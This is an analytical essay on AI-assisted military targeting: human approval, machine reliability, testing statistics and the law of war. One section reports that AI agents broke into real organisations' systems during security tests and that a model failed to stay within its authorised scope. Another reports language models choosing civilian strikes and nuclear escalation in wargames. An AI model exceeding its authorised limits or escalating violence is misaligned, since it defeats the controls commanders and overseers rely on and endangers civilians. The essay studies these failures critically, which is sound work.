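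For the same reason, a charge of "over-reliance" needs care. It blames the people who used the tool, perhaps rightly, but officials also told Bloomberg that the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours had left less time to finalise them. If staff could meet the pace their commanders set only by trusting the software, the decision to trust it was partly the commanders'.

### What real approval would take

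Defenders of human approval can reply that all these cases are examples of bad approval. They argue that an approver who has enough time, independent information, proper training and real power to refuse will make the decision in substance as well as on paper.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. The Jerusalem Post commentary argues that a soldier who approves each strike for five drones is clearly in control, but that with 50 or 100 drones the role becomes symbolic. Suppose each drone requires approval once every ten minutes. The soldier has two minutes per decision with five drones, 12 seconds with 50, and six seconds with 100. An army could fix this without changing the software, by buying fewer drones or hiring more soldiers, but it would lose some of the speed that made it want the system.

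In the Minab case, reviewers needed evidence from outside the database, and a recent satellite picture might have been enough. More time spent rereading the same record would not have helped. Until recently the Pentagon had units whose work included mapping civilians around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No one from these units reviewed the school. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory, and it remains unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

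Software may supply some of the missing evidence. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work, who is not a neutral source, says they have already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps. Such checks are promising because they could run on every target, but staff may trust them as they trusted Maven and stop looking for problems the checks do not cover.

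Operators' training has to include the machine's failures. A Patriot crew that had practised on false alarms would at least have known what one looked like. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns against over-reliance on AI output, but the warning does not give operators that practice.

An officer's power to refuse is harder to observe. If an officer approves every nomination, the record won't show whether the machine is excellent or the officer isn't checking. An army could find out by adding a few nominations it knows are wrong to the queue, with a safeguard against anyone acting on them, and counting how many the officers reject. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. An officer who is penalized for slowing down a campaign will probably refuse less often, and the same test could reveal this.

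The case for real approval is therefore plausible but thinly supported. The failures show that its conditions were missing, but not that meeting them would have prevented the harm. The Biden administration built up the civilian-protection staff in response to a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look safer than they are, and that agencies should show evidence that their oversight works before they rely on it. For targeting, that would mean publishing, or at least collecting, data on how often approvers catch errors. Nothing public shows that the armies in these cases did so.

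### If the recommendations were never wrong

Most objections to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations would no longer hold if the machine made no mistakes and its users had good evidence of that. An officer who accepted every recommendation would not be trusting the machine too much. Nobody would need a minute to spot a false alarm, and there would be no wrongful deaths for which a nearby operator could be blamed.

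But "the machine" has to include its data. Maven may have processed the Minab entry exactly as its makers intended, but the entry was still false. Even if engineers perfected the software, the danger would remain unless someone also kept every record accurate. That is a technical obstacle, although clerks and analysts would do much of the work.

The law of war permits an army to attack a lawful target but generally does not oblige it to, so even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whether to kill a particular man, capture him or leave him alone. An officer who has 20 seconds and checks only that the target is male does not make that choice, however accurate the list is. The commander who told officers to adopt the whole list made that choice for everyone on it.

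## Which of these decisions can machines make reliably today?

An officer who orders an attack on a truck has to settle several things first. Machines already do some of this work well and some of it badly, and for one part of it people disagree about what a good answer would be. Suppose a drone is flying over a farm track. A complete decision to attack involves at least six tasks:

1. Detection: noticing that something is on the track.
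2. Classification: recognising it as a pickup truck.
3. Status: working out whether the people in it are fighters or civilians.
4. Surrender and injury: noticing that a fighter has given up or is too badly hurt to fight, since the law protects both.
5. Weighing: judging whether the expected harm to a family in the farmhouse would be excessive relative to the military value of the truck.
6. Change: noticing that one of these answers has gone out of date.

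### Finding and recognising objects

Developers train a detector on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and labelled them. The training process adjusts the software until its predictions mostly match the labels. This method suits detection and classification because the picture usually contains enough information to determine the answer. Two people looking at a clear photograph of a tank will agree that it shows a tank, so developers can easily collect correct answers and count the software's mistakes.

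Target detectors work better the more closely the battlefield resembles the images they were trained on. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors, none of them trained on military images, on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles from military sites in France and Norway. Scores are in average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Every detector scored at least 58 on people who appeared large in the frame, but none scored above 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

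That score of 10 is harsh because the measure counts a detection only if the software's box fits the object closely, and some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. Liezenga and colleagues also concluded that training on military pictures is still crucial, so a purpose-built detector should do better. But a drone beginning a search has to work with small objects seen from above.

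Ukrainian developers report more encouraging results. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts drone software's target-recognition range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can distinguish infantry, cars, minivans, artillery and tanks. These figures do not measure how often the software is wrong, and they come largely from people who make or use it.

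Enemies also try to hide targets and create false ones. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also lists these tactics among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both could be true at different times, because software can learn to recognise existing decoys but may miss new ones until it learns to recognise those too.

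Camouflage may make a vehicle harder to classify even when a system can still detect it. The test pictures in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) include 303 of camouflaged military vehicles, mostly taken close up and at ground level. The vehicles are still easy to see, but netting and branches hide the details that distinguish one type from another. If users restricted a weapon to attacking one model of howitzer, it could therefore detect a vehicle but misidentify its model.

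Machines can do these two tasks fairly reliably when the equipment is distinctive, visibility is good and conditions are like those of their training. They do worse when the target is small, hidden or disguised.

### Fighters, civilians and people who have given up

The next two tasks are harder because the answer may not be visible. In a simulation described in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three AI models that can interpret images directed drones against intruders. On average, 70% of the contacts were hostile drones, 15% were birds and 15% were harmless civilian drones. Over 240 games, the models attacked a bird at most once, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times, and the worst did so more than a hundred times.

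A bird's outline identifies it, but a civilian drone can have the same outline as a hostile one. The models had to tell the drones apart by colour, markings and build, which were visible in the pictures. There may be even fewer visual clues on a real farm track. A farmer and a fighter can drive the same truck in the same clothes, and the difference between them may be what they did that morning, which a better camera would not reveal. A soldier watching the track may not know either, but can sometimes wait or ask somebody who knows the village.

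Software without that context relies on whatever traits correlated with being a fighter in its data. In the UN talks in 2023, the State of Palestine warned that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy", as JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* recounts. Humans take much the same shortcut, as when officers reportedly checked only that Lavender's targets were male.

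Some weapons mostly don't require a judgment about whether a person is a lawful target. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims guns at them. A small drone has nobody on board, so a mistake about its owner will usually destroy property rather than kill someone.

A soldier may surrender by raising both hands, dropping a rifle, waving a shirt or walking slowly towards the enemy. Some soldiers fake surrender to get closer, and a soldier lying still may be wounded or may be a sniper. An observer often needs to have watched the previous minute to tell these cases apart. A detector may have no suitable labels for these cases. Liezenga and colleagues used a single class for all people, and the categories that CSIS lists for ZIR include infantry but not people who are surrendering.

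No public figures appear to exist for how often any weapon's software recognises a surrender or a serious wound, but there is a real need for such recognition. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

### Weighing harm and noticing change

Weighing civilian harm against military advantage involves a judgement and a prediction of how many civilians an attack will kill. Software can help with the prediction, using the type of building, the size of the warhead and the time of day. An army that investigates its strikes can check these predictions against what happened.

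Object recognition works because developers could train it on examples with agreed labels, but they have no such examples for judging whether the number of civilian deaths from a strike is excessive. There is no agreed measure of excess, so experts labelling a thousand past strikes would disagree about many of them. A developer could train software to match one army's past decisions, but the software would then reproduce that army's tolerance for civilian deaths, which a court might find too high.

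Armies do use numbers in these decisions, but to determine who decides. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recounts that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 non-combatants reportedly went as high as the US Secretary of Defense for approval. The threshold did not settle whether the expected deaths were excessive, so a machine that applied it perfectly would still leave that judgement to somebody else.

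This also limits the thought experiment about a machine that makes no mistakes. People can easily say what such a machine would do when shown a tank, but they can't say what the correct answer on proportionality would be, except in extreme cases. Better engineering does not remove that obstacle, though the same obstacle makes human commanders hard to grade.

Machines can detect changes that their sensors register. Tracking software updates a vehicle's position continuously, and the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, an American drone in use in Ukraine, helps operators tell whether a vehicle has run recently or its crew has abandoned it. As with the radar munition, news of a ceasefire has to reach the weapon some other way. The software can also fail to detect that its surroundings have become unfamiliar. A classifier trained on ten kinds of vehicle may assign an eleventh to one of those ten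 with high confidence. Developers can add a check for unfamiliar objects, but they have to test that check too.

### What Ukraine's drones are left to decide

Most of the published figures from Ukraine concern terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. A pilot flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera, but Russian jamming or terrain often breaks the link just before impact. The pilot therefore picks a target while the video is still clear, and the software locks on and keeps steering if the link fails. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, does this for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a Le Monde report relayed by the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

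CSIS says autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise for The Fourth Law's module, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary data from one brigade. RBC-Ukraine adds that all of the first ten test launches hit.

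Such a gain is plausible, because jamming was a major cause of the misses. Its exact size is much less certain, because the figures rest on interviews, one brigade's early data and a handful of test launches, and manufacturers had an interest in some of them. The Australian Army Research Centre has observed that systematic study of Ukraine's drone experience has not kept pace with operations. "Success" is also loosely defined. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

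The percentages measure steering. A drone that reaches the truck its pilot marked counts as a success, whether the truck carried soldiers or a family. The pilot had already found the truck, recognised it and judged who was inside, and the software only had to track it as the angle and light changed. Tracking errors still matter, because if the lock slips to a car beside the truck, the drone switches targets without anyone deciding that it should.

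CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The account of the ten drones near Chasiv Yar contradicts this, though the researchers could easily have missed one small trial. But without video from those drones, nobody knows what they flew past or misidentified, so the attack gives no error rate.

Meanwhile, use of the software has spread. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The newsletter Trench Art reports that small FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Armies evidently trust machines with the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, but these figures don't measure how well a drone would choose its own target.

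### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read reports and propose plans, so they seem suited to tasks that need context. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project uses them to draft operational plans and rehearse those plans in wargames. Researchers have begun to test what these models choose when the options include killing people.

According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested in a 2024 wargame were prone to sudden escalation. Drinkall adapted that wargame so that one language model at a time played all six countries in an air war over 14 turns. Each country took three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall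 ran the game 30 times with each of three models.

Every model struck civilian targets in some runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in about two-thirds of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third and Google's Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4% of a run's 252 actions, so a fault that is rare in any one action can still occur in most runs. The average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use site also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

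The options named their targets, such as the hospital, so these were not failures of perception. However, half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no humans played the same game for comparison. The developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates are out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, choosing their moves simultaneously from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war, but in two of these the model had chosen a less extreme move, which a rule that simulates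 accidents raised to the top of the ladder.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference. Still, attack decisions often come with deadlines, and a commander would want to know whether a deadline changes the advice.

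The largest of these tests used single questions instead of playing out a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. Some of the team work for Scale AI, which sells language-model planning tools to the Pentagon. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

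GPT-5.2 was in both studies and looks far more restrained in the second. One study counts single answers and the other counts whole games with many turns. Even so, either study alone would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the other's setting.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation may come from the method, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. But an officer who asked a planning tool the same question twice could also get different answers. Consistency alone would not make a model reliable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the steadiest answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

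Details that should not matter can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict, varying only the language of the prompt. They report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

None of these games shows what a model would do in a real war. Abstract wargames may also push human players towards escalation, because they don't have to picture the dead. But the tests give good reason not to hand the weighing task to a general-purpose language model, because its answer may vary between runs, or with the language used or the time limit.

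### Agents that exceed their instructions

A commander who confines a weapon to one valley until noon relies on it to stay within those limits. A timer can disarm a simple munition. A language-model agent, a program that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out, is harder to confine because it may plan steps that nobody authorised or foresaw.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

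These incidents involved software agents, not weapons, so they do not show how often a military system would do the same. But they weaken the argument that a person who sets a weapon's limits in advance has decided what it may attack, because that argument depends on the limits holding. The obvious precaution is to enforce the limits outside the model, for instance with a separate circuit that disarms the warhead beyond a certain line. More capable models will not necessarily follow their instructions better; GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a model that OpenAI had already released.

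### Human error as the standard

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines should be compared with human soldiers rather than with the standard of perfection used so far. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and elsewhere, he argues that a robot need not act from fear, anger or a wish for revenge, all of which have led soldiers to kill unlawfully. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. On this view, a machine may be worth using if it breaks the law less often than the soldiers it would replace, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

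The loss of the British Tornado shows the force of this. With no crew to protect at the Patriot battery, its owners could have programmed it to wait, which would probably have saved the jet. (They would have had to accept losing the battery whenever the missile was real.)

*Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of US soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. A machine can log everything it does, but someone still has to preserve the log and hand it over.

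But a lack of fear does not help a drone tell a farmer from a fighter if its images don't show the difference. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 suggests that a lack of emotion does not guarantee steady behaviour either, though Arkin had in mind robots with explicit rules of engagement, not chatbots. A machine would also lack the feelings that restrain soldiers, such as pity and a reluctance to kill.

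A fair test would give soldiers, machines, and soldiers working with machines the same scenes, information and time to decide. The scenes would include civilians, decoys, wounded soldiers and people surrendering, and the organisers would know what was really in each one. They would count both wrongful attacks and failures to attack real threats, because otherwise a machine that never fired would get the best score. A separate problem is working out how many scenes would be needed to establish a very low error rate.

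The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that soldiers strike wrongly in 5% of 200 attacks and machines in 2% of 1,000. The machines are more accurate but make 20 wrongful strikes, compared with the soldiers' 10. If cheap drones lead an army to attack more often, Arkin's comparison could favour the machines even as more civilians die.

Very little of this evidence exists. Both Drinkall and Jensen et al. list the lack of human answers as a limitation. An earlier study by Lamparth et al. (2024) gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis scenario and found that the models tended to be more aggressive. That counts somewhat against Arkin's view, but the study concerned strategy, and the models it tested are now old. Human conduct is also poorly known, partly because some soldiers would not report a comrade's crime, which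 keeps it out of the statistics.

An army could run much of the test now on a training range, with actors playing the civilians and the wounded. It could not use the same method to score how well a machine weighs civilian harm, because the judges would first have to agree on which attacks were excessive.

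## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose an army tests its drone in 100 staged scenes on a training range, with actors playing farmers and fighters, and the drone never attacks anyone it should have spared. The army may have been lucky, because a drone that makes a wrongful attack in one scene out of 50 would still get through all 100 without a mistake about 13% of the time.

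### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that a system fails in any one trial. Suppose too that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The system passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which such a record would happen only one time in 20:

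(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who run n trials without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate than that would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing all n trials without a failure. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the system's failure rate is below 3/n. Drug regulators use the same rule to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

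To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need 3/0.001, or about 3,000, trials without a failure. For very small tests, they should solve the original equation exactly. For example, the Ukrainian guidance module's ten successful test launches are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

A single failure makes the required test much longer. Testers then look for the p at which they would see no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

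(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if there are no failures, and about 4,740 if there is one. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, who also count rare events, gives the corresponding limits on np, the number of trials times the failure probability, as 3.00 and 4.74. Multiplying these limits by 1,000 gives the number of trials.

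| Failures during the test | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 3,890 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 5,320 | 6,300 |

Testers have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

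A system that is reliable enough can also fail the test. One that makes an error only once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. A system that never made errors would always pass, but after 3,000 trials its users could still claim only that it makes an error less than once in 1,000 trials.

### What the record of driverless cars shows

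*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

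That figure applies only if no deaths occur. If some did, and the company wanted to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving with the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least where deaths were concerned.

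The number of years in their estimate is now out of date because fleets have grown. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. It counts all such crashes, whoever was at fault.

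Waymo estimated human crash rates from police crash records and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo added an estimate of the unreported ones to the human figure for injury crashes. It did not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. However, Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

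Waymo publishes these results about itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The reductions are large enough that moderate flaws in the comparison would probably not reverse them. The results are therefore good evidence that a machine can drive these streets with fewer injuries than the people who drive there now. But those people include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone because nobody records how many miles they drive.

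The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report them separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. With one death, the requirement would rise from 275 million miles to about 435 million. (The national rate includes highways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.)

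Waymo could collect most of this evidence only by putting its cars into public use. Before each release, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. An army that wanted the same kind of evidence for a weapon would have to gather much of it by using the weapon to attack people.

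### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

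Testing can take impractically long even when programmers fix each bug as they find it and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

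These arguments are strongest for extreme standards. Weapons don't have to meet a standard of one failure in a billion, and 3,000 trials with cheap drones would be expensive but possible. Even if no drone failed, though, the trials would provide little evidence of reliability in battle unless they resembled battlefield conditions.

### Why weapons are harder to test

Weapons testers can often run only a few trials, because a trial can destroy the weapon. American laboratories that sample nuclear weapons typically want 90% confidence that at least 90% or 95% of them work, according to *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010). For a large stockpile, this takes 22 or 45 tests, respectively, without a defect.

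Testing that uses up weapons also weakens the claim about the remaining ones. If a laboratory tests 37 of 100 weapons and finds no defects, it can be 90% confident that no more than five of the original 100 were defective. But all five could be among the 63 remaining, so the laboratory can claim only about 92% reliability for those, down from 95% for the original 100.

Sampling this way finds defects that vary between copies, such as a bad fuse, but a flaw in targeting software is present in every copy. Flying 3,000 times over the same field with the same truck would be closer to one trial than to 3,000, so testers have to vary the scene to find such a flaw.

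Conditions on a test range also differ from those in a war. Range staff can bring in vehicles, smoke and decoys, but they have to guess which civilians will be nearby and how those civilians will behave. If the actors playing farmers always stay on the road, a test record without errors is very weak evidence of how the system would perform in a village at harvest time, when people are in the fields with machinery.

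Test results are a weaker guide to a weapon's reliability when an enemy is looking for ways to fool it. Suppose software fails to recognize a howitzer in one test scene out of 1,000, because that scene contains an unusual pattern of netting. Once enemy crews notice, they can put the same netting over every gun, and the weapon will miss most of them even though its software has not changed. Other drivers do not normally look for ways to make a Waymo car crash, so its past record is a better guide to its future performance.

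The army will probably respond by retraining the software, which makes the old test results less relevant. Waymo faces a milder form of this problem. It pools miles driven under different software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare, and it evaluates each new version before release. That seems reasonable if new versions generally drive at least as well as old ones. But a target recogniser retrained to detect targets under new netting may have become worse at recognising tractors. A cautious tester would restart the count after every change, which would require about 100 new trials a day if the army updated its software monthly.

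Even counting failures is difficult in a war. Waymo's cars record their crashes, and injured people can complain, but the drones near Chasiv Yar sent back no such record. An army could use such a weapon a thousand times without learning the outcome of each use.

### What simulation and testing by component can add

Simulators can run millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But all of these crashes had happened to human drivers, so the exercise could not reveal kinds of crash that only software would cause.

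Simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. A million runs without a failure would put the failure rate inside the simulator below about three in a million, but they would not show how closely the simulator matches the world. If every simulated soldier surrenders by raising both hands, the software may do very well in simulation but shoot a real soldier who surrenders by waving a shirt. Another million runs would not expose the error.

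Butler and Finelli accept that testers can sometimes establish very high reliability if a system receives few inputs and they can test it far faster than it operates. A program that classifies pictures may suit this approach. At a tenth of a second each, it could classify 3,000 pictures in five minutes. Collecting 3,000 independent battlefield scenes and finding out what was in each one would take longer.

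Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately. Kalra and Paddock point out that ordinary car parts are simple enough to test in a laboratory, where engineers can inflate an airbag at many temperatures and check that it fills in time. A timer that disarms a munition at noon, or a circuit that disables its warhead outside a permitted area, is also simple enough to test this way. Thorough tests of these parts would help show that the commander's limits will hold, but they would not show what the munition will attack within those limits.

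Testers can multiply the error rates of separate parts only if the errors are independent. Suppose a weapon fires only if two programs both identify a target, and each wrongly identifies a civilian vehicle once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle once in 10,000 times. Testers could check each program's rate with about 300 error-free trials, whereas checking the combined rate directly would take about 30,000.

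The shortcut works only if the errors are independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish this for software that must be extremely reliable. Two programs that use the same camera may well mistake the same tractor for a howitzer. Adding a second program could still make the weapon safer, but nobody could claim the full hundredfold improvement without running the longer test.

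### Succeeding half the time

Scores for AI agents may measure something other than reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests such agents, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

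This is impressive for a software assistant whose work somebody will check, but the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. At 80% success, its horizon is reportedly only about three hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such 80% figures as very uncertain and perhaps about 20% too low. Even if the true figure is nearer four hours, the model would fail one time in five on tasks of that length, 200 times the rate allowed by a standard of one failure in 1,000.

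METR's tests are also too small to demonstrate that standard. They contain about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and METR has run each model roughly eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Even if a model succeeded all eight times on one task, its failure rate on that task could still be 31%. The tasks involve software and research engineering, so they also do not measure how well a model would choose targets.

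### Choosing the acceptable failure rate

Before testers can calculate how many trials they need, somebody has to choose the highest acceptable failure rate and how confident testers must be that the system meets it. Statistics cannot settle either choice. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, 50% confidence would require 693 trials without a failure, and 99% confidence would require about 4,600.

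People also have to choose what to compare the machine with. A government could require a self-driving car to match the average driver or a sober one, or could accept a slightly worse car at first in the hope that it will improve. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Waymo says its own crash comparison is not meant to show that its cars are "safe enough". Legislators and regulators have to decide what is safe enough, and the rules for self-driving vehicles differ from place to place.

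The law gives very little guidance on how reliable a weapon must be. The Pentagon's directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but sets no number. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians without specifying how often a machine may mistake a civilian for a fighter. An engineer can report that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 trials, but the lawyers who review new weapons must decide whether that is good enough. If they accept whatever rate the engineers have demonstrated, the legal standard will depend on how much testing the budget allowed.

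They also need to specify the unit the rate applies to, such as a mission or a vehicle encountered. Suppose the law allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrongful strike per mission. In the earlier illustration, the munition that searched a small area for half an hour encountered five civilian vehicles resembling its target. To stay within the limit, it could misidentify no more than about one such vehicle in 5,000, and demonstrating that would take 15,000 error-free trials. The wide search encountered 500 such vehicles, so the limit would be one in 500,000 and demonstrating it would take 1.5 million error-free trials. If commanders kept searches small, the weapon would need far less testing.

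## Does the existing law of war require a human to decide?

The law of war does not expressly require a human to choose each target. Lawyers disagree about whether it implies this requirement, and they argue mostly over a few articles of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* (1977), the main treaty on how armies may carry out attacks.

### Whom the articles address

| Article | Duty | Who must perform it, according to the text |
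|---|---|---|
| 36 | Determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances | The state that develops or acquires the weapon |
| 48 | Distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian and military objects | The parties to the conflict |
| 51 | Do not attack civilians, attack indiscriminately, or launch attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm | Not stated |
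| 52 | Attack only military objectives, and in case of doubt presume that a home or school is not one | Not stated |
| 57(2)(a) | Verify targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack if the expected harm would be excessive | "those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Not stated |

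The rules that name nobody use the passive voice. For example, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Such rules forbid an outcome without specifying who must prevent it. Of the rules in the table, only Article 57(2)(a) identifies people by the work they do, so most of the argument about human judgement concerns that clause.

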